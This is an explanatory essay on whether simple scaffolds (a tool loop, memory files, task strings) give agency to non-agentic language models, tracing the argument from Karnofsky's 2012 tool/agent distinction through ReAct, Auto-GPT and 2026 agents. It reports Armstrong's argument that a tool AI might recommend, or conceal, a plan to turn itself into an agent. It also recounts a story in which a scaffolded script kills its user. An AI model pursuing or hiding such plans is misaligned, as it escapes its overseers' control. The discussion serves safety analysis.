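# The argument that scaffolds cheaply supply the agency a non-agentic model lacks

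## The argument and the terms it uses

Some researchers hope to make advanced artificial intelligence safe by building systems that only predict things or answer questions. Such a system might answer chemistry questions better than any chemist without having any goals. It would then have no reason to deceive its users, gather resources or resist a shutdown.

The usual objection is that the missing parts are easy to supply. A goal can be a sentence of English in the system's input, and a memory can be a text file. A short program can repeatedly run the system's answers as commands on a computer, feed back the results and prompt the system for the next step. If so, a developer who has built an AI without goals has built most of an agent, and anyone with access to it can add the rest. The dispute predates today's language models and took its present form in a 2012 argument about Google Maps.

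### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his complaints was that the institute took for granted that a powerful AI would be an agent. Most software is not an agent. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick anyone into taking a particular road.

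Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two-step sets of instructions that differ only in the second step. A tool calculates which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D, and then displays A to the user with its likely consequences and the main alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes A. In code, the two can differ only in the last line, which is report(A) for the tool and execute(A) for the agent. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose the harmless second step wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and he thought they could do so with nearly all existing software. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its top answers with a score for each.

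The separation also works in reverse, because anyone with a tool that calculates A can write the line that executes A without understanding the calculation. "Tools can be used to build agents," one of Karnofsky's readers wrote under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the passage. Another wrote a joke about a tool for achieving peace on earth. The tool's report ended with an invitation to press Enter, and two years later only crickets were left. The human in the joke still makes the final decision, but it takes only one keystroke.

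Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, in a race for power. He answered that the remedy would then be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, a different project from working out how to give an agent good values. He also allowed that a tool might gain some autonomy in collecting data, as its owners dropped steps of human review that had proved reliable. Owners who do that are gradually turning a tool into an agent through a series of sensible decisions.

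By 2016 he was less confident in tools. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He had also counted on being able to see how a program reaches its answers, and deep learning seemed to make that extremely hard. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

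Language models have since revived the distinction in a slightly different form. The calculation now happens inside a network of billions of numbers, and nobody can read it as a list of options and scores. But calculating and executing are, if anything, more clearly separated than in Google Maps, because the network outputs text and separate software determines whether anything happens as a result.

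### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model is a trained network that takes text, and in many cases images, as input and gives a probability distribution over what text comes next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". To produce a paragraph, a program repeatedly draws a small piece of text from the distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again. In any one call, the model can read only a limited amount of text, called its context window. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so they keep no record of earlier calls.

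A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. The assistants most people use started as base models and then went through further training to follow instructions and complete tasks. The safety hope concerns a non-agentic model, meaning one whose training gave it no preference about what happens in the world as a result of its outputs. A base model is the closest familiar example. A model rewarded for completing tasks may well not qualify.

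The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the prompts, runs the model's tool calls and decides when to call the model again. A tool call is model output that the scaffold runs as an action, such as a shell command or a web request. The model and scaffold running together are a scaffolded agent, and the task string is the part of the prompt that states the agent's goal. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) distinguishes a bare model, which answers a query in one pass, from an agent, which gathers what it needs, acts, observes what happened and adjusts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes an agent more simply as a fixed language model, a general computing device, and software that joins the two in a loop until the agent halts.

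The terms are not yet standard. Many writers in 2026 call the joining software a harness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "harness" for the component that turns the model's outputs into actions and the outcomes back into inputs, and "scaffold" for the extra software that provides tools, memory and planning modules. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the whole wrapper. The wider sense suits this argument better because the argument concerns everything outside the weights.

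None of this settles what agency is. The most useful account comes from LawZero, the AI safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose researchers are trying to build a powerful AI without agency and so have a practical reason to define it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI* (2026), rest agency on three pillars:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code.
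- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred outcomes. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained simply to fit its observations lacks it, but would acquire a preference if its designers gave one class double weight for no reason in the data.
- **Intelligence** is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, through learning, memory and reasoning.

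Each pillar comes in degrees, and an entity is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all of them. Bengio and colleagues argued in an earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), that dangerous agency requires all three. An intelligent system with goals cannot affect the world if it has no means of acting, and without preferences it has no basis for choosing what to do, whatever means it has. LawZero therefore plans to increase intelligence as far as possible while limiting the other two pillars.

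Critics of the non-agentic approach can accept this definition and use it in their own argument. On LawZero's account, only intelligence has to be in the weights. Tools are affordances, and the scaffold supplies them. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that although a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, deployment scaffolding can easily make it so, as can instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Humans are agents, so a model that imitates human text will often continue it as an agent would when the context sets up a goal.

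That concession covers ordinary text predictors, and LawZero intends its own design to be less prone to such imitation. But *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states that its safety guarantees do not rule out using its predictor as part of an agentic system.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak describes the same idea more simply, comparing a pretrained model to a forklift for intelligence, which lifts whatever its operator wants lifted. The model is a "brain" without goals. Combined with a simple "will", it forms an agent that can do very sophisticated things with little scaffolding. Barak thinks the separation of the two still helps with safety, but he agrees with the critics that it takes little to combine them.

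### The premises

Laid out step by step, the argument looks like this:

1. Given a situation and an aim, a capable model can predict what an effective agent would do next.
2. Goals, memory, tools and a repeating loop are cheap to add to such a model.
3. Someone will add them.

Therefore the absence of agency in a model's weights guarantees little about the systems that people will build with it.

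The word "effective" is important to the premise about prediction. Few people now doubt that a text predictor can imitate an agent of some sort. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen recalls thinking that the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model from 2020, turned out to imitate agents very well through text prediction alone. But human writing also contains many bad plans, and a faithful predictor will reproduce them as often as they occur. To output what an *effective* agent would do, the model needs to know what works, and the prompt has to make the competent continuation the likely one.

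"Cheap" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a scaffold takes little code, and in that sense the premise is plainly true. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* imagines a very capable text predictor with no wants and no memory. Its user asks for a better way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model answers with a shell script of about eight lines. The script queries the same model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever comes back. It contains a goal, a way to act and a loop, but no lasting memory. In the story, a later copy of the program adds memory by saving results to a database on disk.

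"Cheaply" can also mean for little money. Writing a script costs almost nothing compared with training a model, but every pass around the loop requires another paid call to the model. A scaffold that is trivial to write may therefore be expensive to run, and the running cost limits how many large agents one person can operate.

"Cheap" can also mean that little capability is lost, so that a non-agentic model in a scaffold performs about as well as a model trained to act. Short scaffold code is not evidence of this. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) counts memory, tools, planning modules and supporting infrastructure as scaffolding, and finds that they make models considerably more robust and useful but do not fully make up for the underlying model's weaknesses. That judgement was about the models of early 2025, and models have improved a great deal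 since. Critics of non-agentic AI most need this sense of "cheap" to hold, but it is the hardest of the three to establish.

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* notes that many production systems are already a model plus a scaffold, which largely settles the debate over whether someone will add the parts. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post had described how this tends to happen. The administrator would write something that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator saw the move from question-answerer to tool to agent as a natural progression in any automation. But it had taken long experience and many errors to learn how to do this without the resulting agents making a mess of everything, so "cheap" may not cover the work of making an agent reliable.

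People do leave some dangerous things unbuilt. A commenter on the reposted objection gave the example of cobalt bombs, which no state has made, as far as anyone can tell. The commenter then conceded that such weapons require massive infrastructure and political will, while a software agent should require little more than know-how once computers are powerful enough. Karnofsky's answer, that this is a security problem, therefore keeps some force where a few organisations hold the model and can watch how others use it, but very little where anyone can download the weights.

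### Two older arguments

Two earlier arguments reach similar conclusions by other routes, and people often run them together with this one.

Branwen writes about what builders will prefer. Part of the case is economic, since waiting for humans slows a process down. If human approval takes up a share h of the time each decision needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. Human judgement may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

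The rest of Branwen's case is about learning. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, where to spend its computation and when to consult outside resources, so it should become more intelligent as well as more useful. Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent can always match the best tool, since an agent whose only action is to communicate is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

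This is in slight tension with the scaffolding argument. If training for action produces much better agents, then a pure predictor in a scaffold is a less capable agent. Branwen forecasts that competition will push builders away from pure predictors altogether. The scaffolding argument concerns a developer who resists that pressure, trains a model with no goals, and assumes that this is enough to avoid agency.

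Stuart Armstrong saw a danger in the tool's answers. In *Tools want to become agents*, he supposes that someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources at hand. One of those resources is the AI itself, which is better at many things than anything else its controller owns. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan might not include this as an explicit step. It might turn the AI into an agent as a by-product, or arrange for people to consult the tool often and follow its advice.

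The title describes the tool as wanting something, and Armstrong adds that the tool might even hide such a plan, depending on its preferences. Karnofsky's tool has no preferences, so this part of the argument does not apply to it. But even without preferences, a search for high-scoring plans may return "run this AI as an agent" simply because that plan scores well. One commenter objected that a tool instructed to do some finite thing and stop would not create agents. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop does not limit which plan the tool suggests.

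The paperclip script in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* applies Armstrong's idea to a language model. In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it, and the catastrophe happens only in the version where the user runs it. Armstrong's route to an agent thus depends on a person accepting a bad suggestion, while the scaffolding argument requires only a person who wants an agent and sets out to make one.

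In another variant, nobody converts the model into an agent. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that a separate goal-seeking system, itself a poor planner, could query a non-agentic model for plans and forecasts. Agents that would otherwise have started out weak and fairly harmless could then be formidable from the start. The post draws the uncomfortable inference that it might be better to speed up the development of agents and slow that of tool-like planners. This inference assumes that agents are coming anyway, and the post supports that assumption weakly, by saying that machine learning researchers love making things. The narrower point, that a model can serve an agent without becoming one, does not depend on that assumption.

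### Some agent, or a dangerous one

The premises can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that people can turn a capable model into some kind of agent, a system that pursues a stated aim through repeated action. This is hard to dispute and not very alarming. Under a broad enough definition, an air conditioner with a thermostat is also an agent.

The strong conclusion is that people can turn the model into a *dangerous* agent, one that can carry a long and harmful project through setbacks its instructions don't cover. This would follow if scaffolding were cheap in the sense of capability and the model were good enough to begin with, but the shortness of the code does not establish it. Even *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, in which the script ends by killing its user, allows that the model's code might instead rest on mistaken assumptions, with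 errors that spread upwards until the whole program crashes.

The main reply to the scaffolding argument, the competence reply, is based on that possibility. According to this reply, the model's competence at planning and recovering from errors limits how dangerous a scaffolded agent can be. If the model lacks that competence, adding goals, memory, tools and a loop produces an agent that fails well before it can do serious harm.

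## How a loop and tools turn predicted text into action

A scaffold turns a model's text into action by finding something runnable in it, running that, and showing the model the result. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The loop is short enough to print in full.

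### The loop

```
messages = [instructions, tool_descriptions, task]
repeat up to max_turns times:
    output = sample(model, messages)
    append output to messages
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output
    call = parse(output)
    result = run(call)
    append result to messages
return "stopped: turn limit reached"
```

The first line assembles the prompt from standing instructions, a description of each tool and the task string. The scaffold then samples from the model until the output is complete. The instructions specify a fixed format for tool calls, such as a tool's name followed by its arguments in brackets, so ordinary string matching can detect them. If the scaffold finds a call, it runs the tool, appends the result to the messages and samples from the model again. If it finds none, it treats the output as the final answer and stops.

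Pirch and colleagues illustrate their slightly longer version with the task of putting next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. A run with two hypothetical tools and a user in Berlin might take three turns.

| Turn | What the model decided | What the scaffold did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To get the data first. It output `get_forecast("Berlin", 7)`. | Built the prompt, including the user's location; found the call; queried a weather service; appended seven days of figures. |
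| 2 | To use one row per day. It output `write_sheet("forecast.csv", ...)` with the figures filled in. | Found the call; created the file; appended a note that seven rows had been saved. |
| 3 | That the job was done. It output a sentence saying where the file was. | Found no call; passed the sentence to the user; stopped. |

The model chose the tools, their arguments and when to stop by continuing a document three times. Before the second turn, the document contained a request for a spreadsheet, a call to a weather service and a week of weather data, so a call to save the figures was very likely to come next. The model kept nothing from one turn to the next except what the scaffold included in its input again. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) make the same division in *Phronix*, a system for improving scaffolds, where the model supplies the capability and the loop around it makes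 an agent.

The line that calls `run` corresponds to Karnofsky's execute(A). If the program printed the call instead, it would be a tool in his sense, even though the model would be the same.

A scaffold for a base model must also cut the output off after each command and insert the real result. A base model only predicts text, and in a transcript of someone using a computer, results follow commands, so the model would otherwise go on to write an invented result.

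### Why a text predictor can choose actions

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains why a system trained to predict text can be good at choosing what to do. People wrote most of the training text, and they wrote it for reasons. In the paper's simplified picture, a writer forms an intention from their beliefs and desires, then produces text to carry it out. The model sees only the text. But the beginning of a text is evidence about its author's beliefs, desires and intention, and these are evidence about how the text continues, so a model that infers them will predict better than one that doesn't.

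Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both sets, even though they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set the internal state to the average for the first type of author, the network wrote that type's propositions 89% of the time. The network didn't learn a consistent set of propositions, because the encyclopedia didn't contain one, but it could continue the work of any one author.

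Prompts can have a similar effect on large models. Andreas discusses an experiment with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered about 38% of them truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories cut it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the questions, and each changed only what sort of person seemed to be answering.

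An agent's prompt also sets up a document in which a capable person has a job to do and tools to do it with, and the likely continuation is that person's next move. Alignment researchers often call a model used this way a simulator, and the characters whose text it continues simulacra. The distinction matters because the simulator need not share a simulacrum's goal. The same weights will continue a transcript of someone trying to sell a house and, in the next call, a transcript of someone trying to stop the sale.

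Andreas did not think this was enough to build a robust agent. Even under the Professor Smith prompt, the model got 42% of the questions wrong. He also listed parts that the models of 2022 lacked, including long-term memory and a way to solve planning problems. Standard planning algorithms search through branching possibilities for as long as they need, while a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a small piece of text) it outputs. Models can get round this by writing down intermediate results, but at that time these notes quickly filled the context window, which held only a few thousand tokens. He expected some of the missing parts to require new kinds of model. A loop supplies some of what he wanted, since each turn gives the model another round of computation and new information.

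### ReAct and the habit of thinking between actions

The pattern that most agents now follow comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Researchers already had prompts that got models to reason step by step in text, and others that got them to output actions. ReAct alternates reasoning and actions. The model writes a thought, then an action, and the scaffold adds an observation.

Yao and colleagues enlarge the agent's set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all pieces of language. An action from L, called a thought, has no effect on the outside world and returns no observation, but it becomes part of the context that the model reads before its next action. For example, writing "I don't see a pepper shaker here, so I should try the cabinet" makes the model more likely to open the cabinet next.

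The main model in the experiment was PaLM-540B, which Google had trained to predict text and whose weights stayed frozen. Its only instructions on how to act were one to six worked examples in the prompt, which people had written by doing the tasks and typing out their thoughts. The experiment therefore fairly tests whether a text predictor can act without being trained to.

ReAct outperformed systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning on between a thousand and a hundred thousand examples. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher on a text game about household chores and 10 points higher on a simulated shopping site.

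The results were less impressive on tasks that required looking things up in Wikipedia. ReAct was better than step-by-step reasoning without tools at checking facts (60.9% to 56.3%), but slightly worse at answering questions that required combining information from several articles (27.4% to 29.4%). Specialised trained systems scored far higher on both. Yao and colleagues read through a sample of ReAct's failures on the multi-article questions and classed 47% as reasoning errors, in which the model often got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. In another 23%, a search had returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering.

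*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation of the successes. Its experiments on the household game found that the gains did not come from alternating thoughts with actions. Performance depended instead on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and even substituting synonyms could hurt it. If this is right, a human who already knew how to do the chores supplied a good part of the plan. The predictor still acted, but to act well it needed both the loop and someone who could demonstrate nearly the same job.

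Model size mattered as well. When Yao and colleagues prompted two smaller versions of PaLM on the combined questions, ReAct did worst of the four methods they compared. After they trained the models further on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct did best.

### BabyAGI and Auto-GPT

In the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, it became clear how little work a scaffold could take to build. Kahn (2023) reports in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small company applying video-game techniques to other fields, uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. He had originally wanted a program to email him the day's AI news. Auto-GPT could search the web, write and run code, and keep notes in an outside database. It quickly rose to the top of GitHub's rankings.

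At about the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, built BabyAGI. He modelled it on his own working day, in which he does the first task on his list, adds others as they come up, and reorders the list at night. The program had GPT-4 do the same with a task list. According to the post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, the work took about three days and GPT-4 wrote all the code. Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* reports that the published version had 105 lines. Nakajima told Kahn that he was primarily an investor and was surprised when developers began to run the program.

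His original program did not execute the model's responses, so it was still on the report(A) side of Karnofsky's line. Within about two weeks, several other developers had modified it to execute them. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* quotes a programmer who spent an evening working with his brother on a coding agent inspired by the program. The user writes tests, and the agent loops until its code passes them.

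So building the scaffold took little code and labour. *On AutoGPT*, a long commentary from that April, says that keeping AI non-agentic works only if people refrain from wrapping code around their models, and that asking them to refrain has not worked. It describes the early start as fortunate because the world would meet weak agents before strong ones.

The agents were weak. One developer, Sully Omar, asked his for market research on waterproof shoes, and it got sidetracked by shoelaces. "They get confused," he told Fast Company Middle East, adding that they could not tell when they were stuck in a loop. *On AutoGPT* found almost no record of real accomplishments, and the favourable reports it found mostly described things GPT-4 could do in an ordinary chat. *GAIA* (2023) is a benchmark of questions that call for browsing and other tools. Auto-GPT averaged about 5% on it, against 4% for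 GPT-4, in figures given by *Eliza* (2025), whereas the best agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored about 65%. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was accidentally running up a large bill for calls to the model.

The agents' problems could plausibly be blamed on either the scaffolds or the models. *On AutoGPT* expected better scaffolds to bring a good deal of improvement and considered getting caught in loops easy to fix. A later comment on the *Agentized LLMs* post attributes the slower-than-expected progress mostly to the models. It says that step-by-step reasoning worked less well than hoped until developers trained models specifically for it, and that agents struggled with web pages until models could view them as images. It also says that companies were keener to improve models than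 agents.

This history gives the competence reply some support. Two people without a large organisation could write the loop in days, but the loop did not make GPT-4 good at long tasks, and two of the main repairs were changes to the model. GPT-4 had also already been trained to follow instructions, so even this modest performance is weak evidence of what a pure predictor would have done in the same scaffold.

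### The same loop in 2026

The loop has changed very little since. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints the loop that controls its robots and describes it as the one that drives coding agents. It has the same parts as the pseudocode above, plus a call at the end to update a memory file. It likewise appends every result to a growing list of messages, and it ends when a response contains no tool call.

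Wang and colleagues' system, Thea, wraps each of a robot's abilities as a tool, so a model can call `navigate_to` or `pick_up` the way a coding agent calls a command to read a file. The model, GPT-5.5 in the main experiments, makes one call per turn, because physical actions are hard to predict and it needs the result of each one before making the next call. Wang and colleagues ran Thea on three quite different robots. To move it to a new one, they write a description of the body and a set of tools, and leave the loop unchanged. In one demonstration, a user asked for a bottle of water, but there wasn't one. Without a script for this sequence, the model used a tool to ask the user which of the available drinks would do, then had the robot fetch it.

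OpenClaw, the most popular agent of this kind, runs on people's own computers and can use their files, email, calendar and command line. Pirch and colleagues report that it appeared in November 2025 and by May 2026 was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, with over 360,000 stars. Its loop sits inside another loop that waits for a trigger, such as a message from the user or a timer, so the agent can start work with nobody at the keyboard. Other developers have since written stripped-down alternatives, such as Nanobot, which they promote mainly for having little code.

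A single tool can be enough for a lot of work. Devarajan and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, used GPT-5.5 to add performance tracing to a genomics program. The run used the command line for 49 of its 50 tool calls. It produced a working trace, though 6 of the 11 decisions about what to trace were wrong.

It also required the model to read 2.84 million tokens, or about 57,000 for each tool call. Totals get this large mainly because the scaffold sends the whole list of messages back to the model at every turn. If the first prompt has c tokens and each turn adds d more, the model reads nc + dn(n − 1)/2 tokens over n turns, so doubling the number of turns can nearly quadruple the total. Providers reduce the cost by charging less for text that the model has recently processed, and scaffolds reduce it by shortening old messages.

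Thea shows another requirement that is easy to miss in software. Wang and colleagues point out that a coding agent can read the exact state of its surroundings, because source code is text, and can find out at once whether an action worked, because commands return error codes and tests pass or fail. Programmers spent decades building these features for their own use. A robot has neither ability by default. It can close its gripper and get no signal about whether the cup is in it. Most of the novelty in Thea is code that supplies these two abilities, by keeping a written inventory of the objects in the room and by checking each action afterwards. The ten-line agent can be that short partly because it runs in an environment that already suited it.

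### What the rest of the code does

Production scaffolds are much longer than ten lines, so one might reasonably conclude that the agency comes from the additional engineering rather than the short loop. This can be tested by looking at what the additional code does and what the system could still do without it.

Much of a scaffold's code deals with permissions. In Thea, a check that the model cannot skip measures the distance to nearby obstacles before the robot's base moves, and blocks the move if there is no room. Coding scaffolds have rules about which commands may run, and often confine the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer. Without this code, the system would still be an agent but would have fewer restrictions.

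Other code handles communication with users. OpenClaw has a gateway that receives messages, checks who sent them and delivers the replies. Thea can ask its user a question or report a delay. These features make an agent pleasant and practical to use, but the weather task above would run without them.

Some of the code manages what the model reads. It selects relevant instructions, keeps the messages within the context window and carries information from one session to the next. Short tasks need very little of this code, but it may be essential for long ones.

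Failure handling makes the most difference to what an agent can achieve. After every attempt to handle an object, Thea calls an evaluator, a separate model that sees only the current camera images and a description of what success should look like. If the evaluator reports a failure, it also gives a reason, and the main model can try again. Wang and colleagues work out how much this should help. Suppose that a step succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the evaluator's verdict is right with probability α, and the agent may make up to k attempts. An attempt leads to a retry with probability r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α, and the step ends in a true success with probability

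p* = pα(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r).

With p = 0.8, k = 5 and the evaluator's measured accuracy of 93%, p* is about 0.98. A task of five such steps succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 33% if the robot moves on after one attempt at each step. If the evaluator guessed at random, retrying would not help. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it overestimates success when the same obstacle defeats every attempt. However, a model that uses the stated reason for a failure to change its approach may do better than the formula predicts.

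The trials on real robots fit this pattern. A rival system based on an earlier planner, SayCan, used the same model and tools as Thea but received no report on whether an action had succeeded before choosing the next. Thea's lead over its competitors was small for putting one object in a basket. It grew when there were several objects, and grew again when the robot had to carry things between tables. So the extra code can add a lot of competence on long tasks. But the evaluator is itself a model, and Thea has no hand-written recovery routines, so the main model decides what to do about a failure. The scaffold contributes by ensuring that the check takes place and that the main model receives the result.

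Agency in the weak sense, the pursuit of a stated aim through repeated action, therefore needs only a short loop and a suitable model. Large scaffolds add reliability and restraint, and a person who wanted a harmful agent would need only the reliability. Even developers who want restraint find it difficult to get right. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, two of them designed with security in mind, and found that several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents enforced their file-access limits at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming messages.

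## How memory lets a model carry work forward

A model keeps nothing between calls, so the basic loop sends it the whole list of messages at every turn. This works for a short task, such as putting a weather forecast in a spreadsheet, but a job that takes days produces more text than a context window can hold, and the list disappears when the session ends. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that in long projects each new session "begins with no memory of what came before."

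A scaffold can carry work forward by saving text and putting it back into a later prompt. Saving text is easy, but it is harder to choose what to save, what to look up and which saved notes to believe.

### Context, files and weights

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, classifies agent memory by whether it is held in the context window, in an external store such as a folder or database, or in the model's weights.

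The context window is the most faithful kind of memory because it holds every message word for word, but its space is limited and constantly rereading it takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues add that models use information in the middle of a long context less reliably than information near either end.

When the messages approach the limit, the scaffold compacts them by asking a model to summarise the older ones and putting the summary in their place. With regular compaction, the total number of tokens the model reads grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns, rather than to its square. If a run of n turns starts with c tokens and adds d per turn, and the scaffold compacts the history every m turns into a summary of s tokens, the total is roughly n(c + s) + dn(m − 1)/2, plus the tokens used to produce the summaries. With c = 5,000, d = 2,000 and 400 turns, compacting every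 50 turns into 3,000 tokens cuts the total from 162 million tokens to about 24 million.

A good summary includes more than the results so far. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trained a separate model to manage the context of agents working on hard search questions, without specifying what it should keep. It learned to keep the task's requirements, useful evidence, current leads, rejected candidates and searches that had found nothing. Dead ends are worth recording because agents otherwise go back to them. For one model, Kimi, an average of 42.6% of the tool calls in a task were repeats. A careless summary can also drop the user's instructions.

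Some compaction code works around the behavior of a particular model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the scaffold. It warns that such workarounds become outdated as models improve.

An external store can be as simple as a folder. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a model create, read, update and delete files that remain available in later sessions. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to get the stored contents back into the prompt. The scaffold loads some files in full before the loop starts. For others, it loads only a name and a short description, and the model opens the file if it seems relevant. Some systems search a database instead. They convert each note and each query into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for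 texts that have similar meanings, and return the notes whose numbers are closest to the query's.

Storing memories on disk costs almost nothing, but the model calls that create them can be expensive. *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) tested Mem0, a popular system that uses a model to extract facts from a conversation. With Claude Opus 5.5, extracting the facts from one long conversation cost $25.88, while answering 152 questions with the entire conversation in the prompt each time cost $17.84. Each question costs less once the facts have been extracted, but it would take 596 questions to recover the cost of extracting them.

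Memory in the weights requires further training on records of past work. The model then has that memory in every call, without using space in the prompt. But each update needs another training run, and nobody can open the weights to correct a single mistaken memory. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness the Memory*, compared eleven kinds of memory in the same scaffold, including one that trained a small add-on to the weights. On a test of learning from new material, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.22 with the add-on and 0.64 with the best external store. Better training methods might narrow that gap. But training changes the model itself, so the scaffolding argument mainly concerns memory in context and files.

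### A two-day job

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its software's 60 modules from an old date-handling library to a new one. On Monday, the user mentions that the export module is off limits, and the agent discovers that one billing test fails at random, even on the old code.

| Moment | What plain code does | What needs the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, start | Builds the prompt from the task string and an empty notes file | Where to begin |
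| Monday, midday, with the context window nearly full | Counts the tokens, requests a summary and swaps it in for the older messages | What the summary keeps, such as the warning about the export module |
| Monday, evening | Requests progress notes, saves them with the date and closes the session | Which discoveries will matter tomorrow, such as the unreliable test |
| Tuesday, start | Opens a new session and loads the task string and the notes | Where to resume |
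| Tuesday, before the billing module | Runs the model's search and returns the matching notes | Whether to search at all, and for what |
| Tuesday, when two notes conflict | Sorts the notes by date | Whether they concern the same thing, and which is current |

In the last row, the earlier note might be that billing must stay on version 4 of the library, and the later one that the finance systems have moved to version 5. Sorting by date puts the later note first, but that note replaces the earlier one only if billing counts as a finance system, which the dates don't show.

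The code in the middle column is short. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a shell script and a single data file. Most of what the large companies add makes the pattern recoverable, secure and easy to monitor.

Even simple code can determine whether an agent follows its rules, though. Claude Code automatically loads rules from a file called CLAUDE.md but not from one called AGENTS.md. On three of Zhang and colleagues' nine tasks, the agent followed the relevant rule in all four runs when the rules were in CLAUDE.md, and in none when the same rules were in AGENTS.md.

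### What to save

In an IBM experiment reported in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 improved more when it kept all its lessons from past tasks than when they were merged into a short list of rules. The agents in the study completed tasks in a simulated set of email, payment and shopping apps, and the same model that ran each agent then wrote lessons from its successes and failures. Merging DeepSeek-V3.2's lessons into twelve rules, which read well, raised its success rate by 2.9 percentage points. Keeping all 191 distinct lessons raised it by 9.5 points, from 79.8% to 89.3%. Of those lessons, 144 had come up only once, so a summariser would easily mistake them for trivia.

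Lessons that come up often can still be wrong. Several runs produced the advice to keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so it treated the first page of five items as the last and missed the rest. The pipeline counted how often a lesson came up but could not check whether it was true, so the researchers corrected this lesson by hand.

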